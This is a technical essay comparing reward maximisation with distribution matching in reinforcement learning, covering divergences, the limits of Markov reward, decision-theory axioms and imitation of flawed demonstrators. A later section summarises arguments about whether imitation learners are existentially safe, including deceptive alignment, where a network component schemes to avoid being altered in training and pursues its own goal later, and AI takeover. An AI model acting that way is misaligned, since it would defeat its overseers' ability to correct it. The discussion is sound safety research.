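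In the translation between rewards and probabilities, the term ln Z drops out only if every policy's episodes last equally long. Otherwise, subtracting it at each step can change the best policy, because it changes how much the agent gains by prolonging an episode. The choice of distribution also restricts which rewards a designer can express. For example, a single Gaussian cannot express a reward with two separate peaks.

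Rewards without an upper limit cause a different problem. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the number of paperclips can grow without limit, whereas a code length cannot fall below zero. The reply was to leave the probabilities unnormalised and compare only differences in code length. This preserves the equivalence with maximising, but an agent cannot match a target whose probabilities sum to infinity.

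### Two rooms and a target of half and half

The table describes agents that maximise an average log-probability, like those of Nasiriany and colleagues. An agent that instead matches a distribution can have a goal that no column of the table represents.

Suppose that a robot enters one of two rooms each morning and stays there all day. Its policy is a single number q, the probability of choosing the left room, and the target gives each room a probability of one half. With fixed rewards for the two rooms, the expected reward is

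q × r(left) + (1 − q) × r(right)

which is a straight line in q. If the rewards are equal, the line is flat and every split is optimal. If they differ, the best policy is always to choose the room with the higher reward. No pair of numbers makes q = 0.5 the only optimum.

| Probability of the left room | Reward 1 in both rooms | Reward 1 left, 0.9 right | KL(agent‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
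| 0.25 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Reading the target as a reward gives ln 0.5 = −0.69 in both rooms, so all splits are equally good and the preference for the even split is lost.

johnswentworth notes that the expected code length is the agent's entropy plus KL(agent‖target), so shortening the code also favours low entropy. To turn maximising into pure matching, the post keeps the entropy constant by adding the source of randomness to the description of the world. In the two rooms this does not bring the preference back. Let the description include a coin that someone tosses before the robot chooses. The new target gives each of the four combinations of room and coin a probability of one quarter. A robot that always goes left produces two of the combinations, each half the time, and so does one that goes left on heads and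 right on tails. The divergence is ln 2 = 0.69 for both robots, so the enlarged target does not distinguish them.

### A reward that changes with the agent

A signal that changes with the robot's behaviour can produce the even split. If the robot chooses the left room 75 per cent of the time, the score ln p(s) − ln d(s) is ln(0.5/0.75) = −0.41 on the left and ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 on the right, so training shifts the robot to the right. At an even split both scores are zero. Agarwal and colleagues deny that the signal in f-Policy Gradients is a reward because it depends on the agent's behaviour in this way.

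Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, work out when this dependence affects training. For a score R that depends on the policy π, the gradient is

∇E[R] = E[∇R] + E[R ∇ ln π]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the second term, because a fixed reward does not change with the policy. When the score is ln p − ln π, as it is for KL(agent‖target), the first term is E[−∇ ln π], which is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Each training step is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning step on the current scores. For KL(target‖agent), the score is p/π and the first term is not zero. The training method leaves that term out, so it does not maximise the average of p/π.

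*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) generalises the two-room case to agents that minimise a convex function of the state-action distribution, such as KL(agent‖target). The distributions that an agent can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so some corner always maximises it, and some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal. But a convex function can have its only minimum inside the polytope. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that for some convex objectives no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

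Their solution is a game in which one program sets a cost for each state and action, and another trains a policy to keep the total cost low. In the two-room example, suppose each room's cost is its share of the days so far minus its target share. The robot starts on the left, which makes the left cost 0.5 and the right −0.5, so it goes right on the second day. Both costs are then zero, and it may choose either room. If it picks the left again, the left room's share rises to two-thirds, and the robot goes right the next day because the cost there is lower. Each day's policy chooses a single room, but the average over K days is never more than 1/(2K) from an even split.

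Any algorithm that can solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem can serve as a component of this method. The designer, however, specifies the convex function, and a program computes the rewards from it. The costs at the end of the game could not specify the goal, because both are zero and an agent trained only on them could settle on any split. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) extends such objectives to several agents, each with its own function of its state-action distribution.

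Eysenbach and colleagues also study a robust version of recursive classification, which assumes the worst case for how often the person visited each state. They prove that the agent then minimises the squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, between its own distribution and that of the examples. The robust agent has to reach many of the example states, whereas the ordinary one can settle for the easiest.

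### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks such rewards can express. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

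One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1". Suppose for simplicity that the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does. Together, the two acceptable policies then earn the same reward as "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" together, because each pair uses every action once in every state. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the other two must too.

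Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, so their theorem does not cover the fair coin, though a reward fails to specify it for the same reason, linearity. Some of their tasks cannot be specified by a target distribution either, so these results do not show that target distributions are better. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies lead to four different state distributions, and a target specifies only one. If the last move is added to the state, a reward for repeating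 it works for this task.

A defender of the deflationary view can also handle a half-and-half target, by scoring texts in pairs. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of a language model that should mention women in 50 per cent of its texts, and say that a reward cannot define this goal because it scores one text at a time. Suppose instead that the reward scores two texts together, giving 1 point when exactly one of them mentions women. If the model mentions women with probability q, the expected score is 2q(1 − q), which is highest only at q = 0.5.

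A reward that scores each text separately can train a model to mention women in 50 per cent of its texts if training also penalises KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues prove that the best policy is then proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)/β), where a(x) is the original model's probability for text x, r(x) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model mentions women in 20 per cent of its texts, a reward of β ln 4 for each text that mentions them multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The designer has to know the original percentage to choose this reward, whereas a target of 50 per cent is the same for every model.

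The dispute is therefore about how much a reward may depend on. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can express. Several, including rewards with an added term for the policy itself and formulas in temporal logic, can each express tasks that the others cannot. The most general formalisms can express everything the less general ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most general ones is practical to optimise. For some kinds of task, including risk-sensitive ones, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists.

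### The independence axiom

The even split also conflicts with a principle of decision theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the independence axiom with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. In symbols, A is at least as good as B if and only if

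pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C

for every C and every probability p between 0 and 1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since the shared part, C, drops out of the comparison.

Suppose A is getting the left room and B is getting the right room, each for certain, and the designer is indifferent between them. With C = B and p = ½, the axiom implies that a coin flip between A and B is as good as a coin flip between B and B, which is just B. If the designer instead prefers A, the same reasoning makes A at least as good as the flip. A designer who strictly prefers the flip to both rooms therefore violates the axiom.

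Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person ranks options by the expected value of some utility function if and only if their preferences satisfy independence and three other axioms. Those three require that the person can compare any two options, that their preferences do not form cycles, and that for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good.

However, "half and half" does not break the independence axiom if it means that the robot should spend half its days in each room. Each record of days is then a single outcome, so the designer can give "left, right" a higher utility than "left, left". Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms always allow a reward that depends on the whole history, namely the change in utility that each new step brings.

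A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom. For any first step t and any two histories A and B, it requires a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t and satisfies

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is the utility. Let t be a day on the left, A a day on the right and B another day on the left, and let the utility be minus the divergence from an even split. The left side is then 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. On the right side, a single day in either room has the same utility, so the bracket is zero and no discount factor works. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise found that the usual sum of rewards needs a stronger condition than the original axioms.

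A designer may instead want a fair coin to decide a single, irreversible choice. That preference violates independence, and even a reward that depends on the robot's full history cannot express it. The state distribution does not distinguish this preference from wanting the robot to divide its time between the rooms, because it averages over both time and chance. A robot that flips a coin once and stays in one room forever has the same long-run state distribution as one that alternates daily, although only the second looks after both rooms.

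In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz traces through several authors the usual argument against such violations, which is that they lead to sequences of choices that leave a person worse off for certain. Suppose the robot values a policy at minus its divergence from an even split between the two rooms. A coin flip between the rooms is then worth 0, and entering either room for certain is worth −0.69. Once the coin has landed on "left", the robot faces the left room for certain and will give up 0.1 points to flip again. After ten more flips it has lost 1 point and is still about to enter one of the two rooms.

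This danger depends on when the agent evaluates its choices. f-Policy Gradients and state marginal matching evaluate the whole policy during training, and the agent then carries it out without flipping again. An agent that recomputed the divergence after every toss would be at risk. It could avoid this by committing to the first result, or by treating "left, chosen by a fair coin" as a different outcome from "left". The second option restores independence, again by adding detail to the description of the outcome.

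Bowling and colleagues report that people were at first sceptical of the axiom, and they connect it with other objectives that expected reward leaves out, such as risk aversion. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the spread of a language model's outputs matters a great deal. Even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, they argue, nobody would want a model that produced only the best text. They grant that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output, though they see benefits in keeping a full distribution there too. They say that calling divergence minimisation reinforcement learning is "just a redescription", because maximising reward without the KL term degrades the model, while minimising a divergence without a reward formulation works well.

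These arguments are weaker for a single goal. Agarwal and colleagues cite Abel and colleagues on the limits of Markov rewards, but a reward of 1 at the goal can express every task that Agarwal's group tested.

### Whether people describe states better than they write rewards

Even where a target and a reward are mathematically equivalent, people may make fewer mistakes with one than with the other. A designer may know what a tidy kitchen looks like without knowing how many points to deduct for a misplaced cup. Other preferences are equally easy to specify in both forms. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe a dialogue system that must never swear but should otherwise behave as before. Its target gives zero probability to texts with swear words and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Writing this as a reward would require the same list of swear words.

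Some evidence suggests that people find reward numbers difficult. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and colleagues' remark that it is hard to assign a meaningful number to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. They also cite experiments in which MacGlashan and colleagues found that people who reward a learning agent tend to respond to its whole policy, not just its current state. For example, a person might praise a dog for sitting, then stop once it sits reliably. An algorithm that treats such feedback as a fixed reward misinterprets it. But the finding concerns feedback during training, so it does not show that the same people could write down an accurate target distribution.

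Abel and colleagues listed two acceptable policies for an agent in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Both policies were very cautious near the fire. A program then computed a reward from the list, and with this reward the agent quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policy was, on average over 50 runs, slightly off from the acceptable ones. However, the usual reward was not meant to express that much caution, and the program needed a complete model of the grid. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

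Eysenbach and colleagues state that arranging a workspace to show a successful outcome is often easier for a person than recording a full demonstration. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and they compare success examples with demonstrations, not with reward functions.

A direct test would give two groups of people the same tasks, with one group writing rewards and the other describing or photographing the states they want. The researchers would train agents on both kinds of specification and ask the people which results matched what they wanted. They would also have to measure each group's effort, since a person who can revise a reward ten times after watching the agent has an advantage over one who supplies a single set of photographs.

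## Targets that cannot be reached, or that contain failures

A designer who cannot write down a target distribution can record a person doing the task and use the recordings as the target. But the agent may be unable to do what the person does, and the recordings may include the person's mistakes. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a task with both problems.

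### Stacking blocks

A person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about 3 seconds each time. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. Christiano argues that, under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

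The target assigns a probability of 0.95 to fast success, 0.05 to failure and 0 to slow success. KL(agent‖target) is 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever succeeds slowly, because the person never succeeds slowly.

The designer might give slow success a small probability in the target, such as 0.001. The best-matching policy then fails and succeeds slowly in the ratio 0.05 to 0.001, so the robot still fails 98 per cent of the time. KL(target‖agent) is infinite for every policy because the robot never succeeds quickly. If the robot has a tiny fixed chance of fast success, this divergence is finite, but the best split between failure and slow success is the same. For the robot to succeed 95 per cent of the time, the target would have to make slow success 19 times as probable as failure, but the recordings contain no slow successes.

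The table compares three things the robot could do, using the original target. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The Wasserstein column uses assumed distances of 1 between slow and fast success, and 10 between failure and either kind of success.

| Robot's behaviour | KL(agent‖target) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
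| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Succeeds slowly 95%, fails 5% | infinite | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always succeeds slowly | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1.45 |

The robot and the person share only one outcome, failure, so for an f-divergence the task has the same form as the single-goal tasks in Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, with failure as the goal. Only the total variation distance stops rewarding extra failures once the robot fails 5 per cent of the time. Even if the robot always fails, it resembles the person poorly. A judge who watches one trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, can identify whose it was 97.5 per cent of the time.

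### When failing becomes part of the goal

The Wasserstein distance corrects the first fault, because it treats a slow success as nearly as good as a fast one. Always failing gives a distance of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while always succeeding slowly gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. But the robot can reduce the distance to 0.95 by succeeding slowly in 95 per cent of trials and failing on purpose in the rest.

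Changing the distances does not help. If the distance between failure and slow success is D, the penalty for a robot that never fails is 0.05 × D higher than for one that fails 5 per cent of the time. A designer who regards failure as twice as bad and raises D from 10 to 20 therefore increases the penalty for never failing from 1.45 to 1.95.

A faster robot that could match the person exactly would also fail 5 per cent of the time, even though it could always succeed. How strongly training pushes it to fail depends on the divergence. If it always succeeds quickly, KL(agent‖target) is only ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05, but KL(target‖agent) is infinite. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano makes a similar observation about Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which trains an agent to match an expert's average score on a list of features. The agent can never do better than the expert, and it reproduces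 every quirk that the features measure.

### What a state distribution does not say

Suppose a delivery robot works in runs of 100 minutes, and its target has it blocking a doorway 5 per cent of the time. One robot blocks a doorway for 5 minutes in every run. Another behaves perfectly in 19 runs out of 20 and blocks a doorway throughout the twentieth. Both robots match the target exactly, though a hospital would much prefer the first.

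Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to averaging over infinitely many runs. Averaging does no harm with an ordinary reward, because expected reward is linear in the distribution. But a divergence is convex, so the divergence of the averaged distribution can be lower than the average divergence of single runs. In the example, the second robot's KL(agent‖target) is 0.05 in a good run and 3.0 in the bad one, or 0.20 on average, while the first robot's is zero in every run.

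In one test, an agent had 12 steps in which to imitate an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two-thirds in another. The policy that was best for the average over many runs missed the expert's proportions in some runs. The policy that was best for single runs matched them every time, but it had to remember where it had already been. An agent without memory that chose the first state with probability one-third at every step would spend exactly four of the 12 steps there in only 24 per cent of runs. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that the two objectives can also differ when runs never end.

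Mutti and colleagues show that the single-run objective becomes an ordinary reward, given at the end of the run, if the state includes the whole history. This supports the deflationary view, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Two states and 12 steps already give 4,096.

Even an average over single runs treats one terrible run as equivalent to many slightly bad ones. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer give bad runs more weight. If z is the cost of a single run, their agent minimises

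(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)]

where β sets how much the designer dislikes risk. Near β = 0 this is the ordinary average. For the delivery robot that concentrates its bad behaviour in one run, it rises from 0.20 to 0.69 at β = 1 and 1.52 at β = 2. For the robot that behaves the same way every time, it stays at zero.

In one example, a robot should divide its time evenly among three rooms, but entering the third may damage it beyond repair. Under a bold policy, the robot tries the third room and sometimes gets stuck. Under a cautious policy, it alternates between the other two. The bold policy is better at low β and the cautious one at high β. The target is an even split in both cases, so the designer has to supply β separately.

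A similar ambiguity arises with many copies of an agent. Twenty delivery robots could each block doorways for 5 per cent of the time, or nineteen could never do so while the twentieth did nothing else. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, split the entropy of a group's pooled distribution into two parts:

H(pooled) = average of H(dᵢ) + average of KL(dᵢ‖pooled)

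where dᵢ is the state distribution of agent i. The first part measures how varied each agent is, and the second how much the agents differ from one another. In both groups of delivery robots the total is 0.20, but with identical robots it all comes from the first part, and with one bad robot it all comes from the second. De Paola and colleagues want agents to specialise, because specialists can explore a large space faster. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes groups of agents that each cover a different region, so that together they cover everything. For a target that contains failures, the same freedom allows one copy to do all the failing.

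A state distribution also does not record the order of events. If a tower of blocks stands half the time and lies in pieces the other half, the robot may have built it or knocked it down. Comparing pairs of successive states would distinguish the two, because the pieces become a tower only if the robot built it.

### Filtering the target

One solution is to remove from the target whatever the agent cannot or should not copy. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) consider a simple robot arm that learns to shelve a book from recordings of a more flexible arm. In some recordings, the flexible arm reaches around a stack of books. The simple arm cannot do this and may hit the stack if it tries. In other recordings, the flexible arm goes over the stack, which the simple arm can also do.

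Their method first trains a policy to follow each recording as closely as the simple arm can. The closer the arm gets, the more weight the recording receives in the imitation training that follows. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), an earlier method used a model that outputs the action needed for each step of a recording, or "None" if no action would work. Such a model can be hard to learn accurately.

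In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) judge feasibility from what the robot has already done. A network learns to reconstruct the robot's own movements. If it also reconstructs a recorded movement well, that movement resembles the robot's experience and gets a high weight. More of the recordings get high weights as the robot learns to do more.

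In a test close to Christiano's example, a simulated agent had to travel 8 metres to a goal, and a trial ended in failure if the agent broke a speed limit. Ten recordings kept to the limit, and ten followed nearly the same path too fast. Plain matching succeeded in 15 per cent of trials and the filtered version in 90 per cent. By the end of training, the average weight was 0.92 for the slow recordings and 0.14 for the fast ones.

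They also trained a four-legged robot to walk up to an object and pick it up. In the 30 human recordings, they deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot could hardly copy. On the real robot, plain matching succeeded in 6 of 40 trials and the filtered version in 30. Unreachable targets are therefore a problem in practice, but filtering can solve much of it when the recordings also contain good behaviour that the robot can copy. Because the weights reflect what the robot has tried, filtering may ignore a useful movement that the robot could learn but has never attempted.

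Filtering by feasibility alone would make the block-stacking robot worse, because it would remove the fast successes, which the robot cannot copy, and keep the failures, which it can. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) combines feasibility with a measure of quality, but here the two filters together would remove every recording. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that the useful recordings are enough to learn the best policy from. That assumption fails here because, as Christiano puts it, the right behaviour for the robot is something the human never does.

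Removing only the failures and then using the Wasserstein distance works. The target becomes fast success every time. Slow success is at distance 1 from that target and failure is at distance 10, so the robot always succeeds slowly. Somebody has to label the failures and choose the distances. With a single target outcome, minimising the Wasserstein distance is the same as maximising a reward of −1 for slow success and −10 for failure.

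### Demonstrations that the agent can copy

The person can also change how they do the task. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a game between a human called Hugh, an AI called Arthur that is learning the task, and an evaluator called Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still always completing the task. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh would learn to take 10 seconds, giving Arthur a success it could copy.

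Christiano's essay on apprenticeship learning applies the idea to a video game in which the human sometimes collects stars and the AI cannot. Eva may learn the rule that any player who collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy this rule would try to collect stars and might score very few points, even if it could match the human's total in other ways. The remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to find a different rule.

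This works only for what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Hugh also has to understand Eva's rule well enough to avoid triggering it, which is easy with stars but may be hard with a large neural network. And the game requires Hugh to complete the task every time, so somebody must already have dealt with failures.

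A person can also demonstrate the task by steering the robot's arm by remote control. The person is then subject to the arm's limits, so the recordings would naturally include slow successes. Christiano further suggests training an AI to imitate a person assisted by another AI, which might handle basic movements while the person combines them into a complex task. He thinks the results could far exceed what people can do unaided, although whether the approach can use all of an AI's abilities is an open question. An assisted person will make fewer mistakes, but any that remain become part of the target.

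### Learning which answers are correct

Christiano regards falling back on maximisation as sensible, and as the only response that researchers really understood at the time. The robot could infer the person's aim and pursue it, or a person could score how well its actions achieve the intended behaviour. Either way the robot would succeed slowly, but the problems of maximisation would come back.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for language models. Developers usually train a model on example answers by maximising the probability it gives them, which amounts to minimising KL(target‖agent). A mathematics question may have millions of correct answers that differ in method or wording. The model needs to produce only one of them, and does not need to reproduce the proportions in which a particular author would write them.

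Matching those proportions can also be impossible because the learner lacks information, even if it has the ability that the block-stacking robot lacks. Suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with two possible answers, and both are always correct. The learner can answer perfectly without any training. But the person giving the examples may choose between the answers arbitrarily, so that their choice on one question doesn't help predict their choice on the next. However many examples the learner sees, it can still face too many new questions to match the person's choices.

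Joshi and colleagues also show that maximising the probability of the examples can lead to wrong answers. In a case that fits one of their theorems, there is one question and two theories about which answers are correct. Under the first theory, the correct answers are A and 100 others. Under the second, they are A and 99 others that are not in the first set. The examples always show A, and the learner must give equal probability either to all the answers in the first set or to all those in the second. It chooses the second set because that makes A slightly more probable, at 1/100 rather than 1/101. If the first theory is true, 99 per cent of the learner's answers are wrong.

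A learner that could repeat A would avoid this, so the result depends on which policies are available. Their other theorem allows every policy that is consistent with some theory. Several policies then tie for the highest probability, so maximising probability does not determine what to do on new questions, and some of the tied policies are almost always wrong. These results show that the usual method has no general guarantee in this setting, but they do not show that it fails on ordinary language tasks.

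Their alternative keeps a list of candidate reward functions, each of which marks some answers as correct. All candidates begin with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight among the candidates that accept it.
2. Look at the example answer, and set the weight of any candidate that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of any candidate that accepts the example but rejects the learner's own answer.

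Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right. Because that answer had the most support, step 3 never adds more weight than step 2 removes, so the total cannot grow. If the examples are all correct, the true reward function never loses weight, and doubles in weight each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is at least 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the candidates not yet ruled out could make almost half a million mistakes.

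If some examples are wrong, a looser version of the rule still guarantees that the learner's score will be close to the demonstrator's. The learner doesn't have to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes, as it would under an exact match, but it won't necessarily make fewer.

The designer still has to supply a list of candidate reward functions that includes the right one. This means describing what could count as correct, which may be easier than describing how a particular person answers. The method stores a weight for every candidate, so it is impractical when the reward functions have many adjustable parameters, as neural networks do. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models to future work.

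Joshi and colleagues differ from Korbak and colleagues on whether the spread of a model's answers matters in itself. When people disagree about the right answer, Joshi and colleagues would have the model describe the uncertainty in a fuller response instead of imitating one member of the population at random. This suits questions about disputed facts, but it works less well when each output has to commit to one option, such as the sex of a character in a short story.

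### Whether imitation is safe

An important advantage of an agent that imitates a person perfectly, Christiano writes, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not plan to take over the world unless the person would. But he objects that an agent that cannot match the person loses this guarantee, because its behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it cannot reach.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defend the narrower claim that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be hard to tell from one.

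Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking control of the whole to pursue its own goals. One argument, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might explain human behaviour by the simpler idea and then act on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure a result, and that a learner capable of such a plan could see the difference. Still, a neural network might, at some stage in training, have learned to plan but not yet have learned the limits of human planning.

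Another argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part of the system that makes these choices might seek more computing power in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter respond that its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of their effects covers only that computation, so this part would have no reason to think it could influence anything else.

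Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from deceptive alignment from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). In this argument, part of a network has its own goal, imitates humans during training so that training does not alter it, and pursues its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that the network must also contain a part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the scheming part only has to pass on that prediction, which a much simpler component could do, so they expect training to gradually remove the scheming part. They acknowledge that their reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

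The main safety argument for imitation assumes that the imitator is good at imitating, which the block-stacking robot is not. How safe a poor imitator is depends on which divergence it is trained to minimise. KL(agent‖target) is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the person would never take, so the robot fails only in ways that the person also fails. The usual training on human examples minimises KL(target‖agent), which penalises such actions far less. Giving them 1 per cent of the probability can add as little as −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. Most of these errors would be harmless slips, and taking over the world would require a long series of well-chosen ones. The argument that the agent won't cause human extinction therefore holds up better than the promise that it never does anything you wouldn't do.

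The argument that imitating a person is safe is weaker, for a different reason, when that person is assisted by AI. The fact that no human has ever taken control of humanity is little evidence of what a human with a powerful AI assistant might do, so the assistant would have to be safe as well.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their defence to agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over the long term. They consider such agents a serious extinction risk and recommend that regulators restrict them without placing the same burdens on imitators. Many language models do not fit clearly into either group, because their developers first train them to imitate human text and then to earn rewards.

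## What a set of examples leaves undetermined

A designer's photographs of a finished task can fit several different goals, even if all the photographs are correct and show only states the robot can reach. Training will settle on one of those goals.

### How often the person visited each state

Eysenbach and colleagues show that a person's examples of success are not enough to determine how likely each state is to be a success, however many examples the person provides. That probability is the person's overall success rate times p(s)/u(s), where p(s) is the share of state s among the examples and u(s) is its share among all the person's visits, including those that failed. The examples give p(s) but not u(s).

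Suppose a person photographs objects they have put away properly. The object is on an eye-level shelf in 80 per cent of the photographs and on a floor-level shelf in 20 per cent. The table gives p(s)/u(s) for four possible records of the person's visits.

| Visits to eye level and floor level | Eye level | Floor level | Better shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 1 | 1 | Equally good |
| 50% and 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 | Eye level, by 4 times |
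| 10% and 90% | 8 | 0.22 | Eye level, by 36 times |
| 95% and 5% | 0.84 | 4 | Floor level, by 4.75 times |

The same photographs are consistent with either shelf being better. Recursive classification assumes that the person visited the shelves in the same proportions as the robot did in its own data. A low robot that makes 90 per cent of its visits at floor level will therefore rate the eye-level shelf 36 times better than the floor-level one, although the person may have found both equally good and the higher one may be much harder for the robot to reach.

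The assumption can even contradict known facts. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 8 is possible only if the person's overall success rate is at most 12.5 per cent. A skilled person succeeds far more often than that, but the method never estimates this rate, so it cannot detect the contradiction.

Other methods also depend on how often the person visited each state. Nasiriany and colleagues use ln p(s) as the reward, and p(s) is proportional to u(s) × P(success | s). Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this reward favours states the person visited often, whether or not those visits usually succeeded. A designer who records every attempt, including the failures, can estimate u(s) and avoid the problem. This isn't possible with photographs from the internet because they come with no record of failed attempts.

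### Preparing for the worst case

The robust version of recursive classification prepares for the least favourable record of visits. With d(s) for the robot's state distribution, and leaving out the person's overall success rate, the robot's score is

Σₛ d(s) p(s)/u(s)

An imaginary opponent chooses u to make this score as low as possible, subject to the shares adding up to 1. The opponent's best choice makes u(s) proportional to √(d(s)p(s)), so it assumes that the person often visited the successful states the robot prefers. Frequent visits would explain why those states are common among the examples, which makes them weaker evidence of success. Putting this choice back into the score gives

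worst-case score = (Σₛ √(d(s)p(s)))²

The squared Hellinger distance between the robot's distribution and that of the examples is

H² = Σₛ (√p(s) − √d(s))² = 2 − 2 Σₛ √(d(s)p(s))

so the worst-case score equals (1 − H²/2)². The robot gets the best guarantee by making H² as small as possible, which means matching the distribution of the examples. The paper's statement of the result omits the outer square, but this doesn't change which policy is best.

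A simpler argument also shows that no policy can guarantee a higher score than matching the examples. A robot that matches them scores at least 1 whatever the person's visits were. But those visits might have had exactly the same shares as the examples, in which case all the example states are equally good and no policy scores more than 1.

| Robot's behaviour | Score if the person's visits were 10% and 90% | Worst-case score |
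|---|---|---|
| Always eye level | 8 | 0.8 |
| 80% eye level, 20% floor level | 6.4 | 1 |
| Half and half | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Always floor level | 0.22 | 0.2 |

A robot that is uncertain what the examples mean thus ends up matching their distribution. It will put a fifth of the objects on the floor-level shelf, even if the 80/20 split only reflects the person's height. Eysenbach and colleagues expect such a robot to keep succeeding if some examples are mislabelled, because it doesn't rely on only a few of them. But a robot that matches the examples exactly also spends time in the mislabelled states, just as it would copy a demonstrator's failures.

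The ordinary method can behave similarly if the agent keeps collecting new data. In a small navigation task with two groups of success examples, an agent trained on a fixed, uniform dataset went straight to the nearer group. When the agent periodically collected new data with its current policy, its final policy visited both groups. Frequently visited states become common in the agent's data, which lowers the classifier's predictions for them.

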